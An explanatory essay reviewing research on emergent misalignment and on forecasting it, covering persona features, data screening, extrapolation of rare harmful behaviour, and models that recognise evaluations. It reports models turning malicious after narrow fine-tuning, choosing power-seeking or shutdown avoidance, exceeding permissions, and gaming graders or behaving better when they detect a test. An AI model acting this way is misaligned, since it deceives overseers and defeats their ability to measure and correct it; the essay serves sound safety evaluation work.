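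Researchers broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these features responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activation made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Li, Dai and colleagues cite research arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for a narrower solution. They found no convincing example of a run that fitted the training data equally well and kept the model better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the idea that training favours the broad solution, though a wider search might still find a narrow one.

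The characters can't be the whole explanation, because the format of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) amplified persona features in aligned models and got misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Li, Dai and colleagues converted training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

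They also dispute that all these models share one internal direction for misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a finding that training on insecure code activated a malicious character when researchers trained a small add-on to a model, but not when they retrained all its weights on the same data.

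The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Models that started out better aligned got worse by a larger amount (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps partly because they had more room to get worse. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences and classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% it cites for insecure code. Bad answers therefore don't always come from malicious training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired each harmful dataset with a harmless one for comparison and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately.

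### Forecasts from the training data

Researchers have since tried to predict such changes before training. One tool is the *persona vector*, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the calculation:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 5) for evil answers and (2, 1) for ordinary ones. The difference, v, is (3, 4), which has length 5. To see how far a training example points in this direction, a developer multiplies its activation by v, number by number, adds the results and divides by 5. An example at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/5 = 4.8, and one at (1, 0.5) scores (3 + 2)/5 = 1. A dataset full of examples like the first would be suspect.

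The 2025 study that introduced these vectors used them for two forecasts, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises. The first uses how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector, which the study found to correlate strongly with how much the model then shows the trait. This requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. The second, as in the example above, scores datasets before training. The study found that maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil by its measure, which a developer who screened the data only for harmful subjects would have missed. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with estimates of how each training example changes the model, and reports higher accuracy.

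Li, Dai and colleagues instead forecast which prompts will bring out the misalignment. They run the original model on the training prompts and average the activations to find their centre. The forecast for a new prompt depends on its distance from this centre:

distance = 1 − cosine(prompt's activation, centre of the training prompts)

One study tested whether a prompt's distance from the training data predicts evil answers, using 822 prompts from real conversations and 12 combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A forecaster can calculate the distances before any harmful training.

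However, the researchers calculated the correlation after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the evilness scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The ordinary linear correlation for these averages was −0.72. If the unexplained variation were independent from one prompt to the next, the correlation for single prompts would be only about −0.2. The researchers also report the result from the best-performing layer of the network, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

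Distance also did not predict how misalignment changed when the researchers paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it. A direction fitted to the evilness scores of fine-tuned models did predict these changes, but fitting it requires results from a model that has already had the harmful training.

Internal features may at least give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. They found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature for dubious characters was already more active with 5% bad examples, when their tests detected no misalignment. They knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models, and a new kind of misbehaviour might involve a different one.

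### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues' method of extrapolating from the most dangerous test queries is useful for tendencies that almost never prevail. They first find each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, either from the probabilities the model gives to particular words or by drawing many outputs. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and keep the ten highest scores. If a fraction 1/n of queries score at least ψ, they assume that for large n

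ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten scores, extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the predicted score back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions have one of a few standard shapes.

An equivalent way to see the pattern is to write each probability as a power of ten. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by a constant. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

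| How rare the query is | Probability of the behaviour | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | −2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | −1.78 |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. No query in the test came close to producing the behaviour reliably, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce it about once in 60 attempts.

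The researchers tested the method, which extrapolates from the ten highest scores, on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

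A second set of tests is closer to the conflict between tendencies. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it to choose between a harmless action and one that gained power or avoided a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method.

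Because these forecasts depend on the ten highest scores, a different sample of test queries can change them considerably. They could also miss misalignment that appears only with a different kind of query. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The models seemed aligned in standard tests, regardless of how much of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when more of the training data was insecure code.

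This gating by context also casts doubt on quick repairs. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in their tests by fine-tuning on about 120 good examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* reports that the research on conditional misalignment found that such training can leave the misalignment intact on prompts that resemble the harmful data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast repairs, but they depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers.

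### When the model recognises a test

The context that selects a tendency may be the test itself. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. It recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. The rates of bad behaviour are then

in tests: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

in use: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

More test cases of the same kind would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise. The extrapolation for rare behaviours would also fail, because most of the test scores would come from the wrong tendency.

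When a model recognizes a conflict test, its behavior can also mean the opposite of what it appears to mean. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should follow the user because graders would reward that. Anyone who scored only its answer would have counted it as following the user. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

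If testers could tell which cases a model had recognised, they could exclude those and estimate the 20% directly. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to identify them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8. It detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

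A model's recognition that it is being graded does not always hide worse behaviour. An Anthropic system card, quoted by a commenter under the forum post, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal representations of being graded. The model earned less reward, but its outputs changed mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. They also found that these representations were less active in deployment than in training. The two rates in the example above may therefore be similar for some models and very different for others, so a forecaster has to measure both.

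OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The drop is large enough to show that behaviour on this test changed, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would be as careful in a situation it took to be real, or rule out a low rate of failure. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The company also clarified which tests it had built after training, since a model can't have learned the right answers to those tests directly.

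Højmark and colleagues train beliefs into the model in a way that makes a test harder for it to recognise, but this advantage may not last. In a reply under the forum post, the research team wrote that training on false documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the invented facts don't fit with everything else they have learned. The team added that developers could probably train even current models to be highly aware of such false facts.
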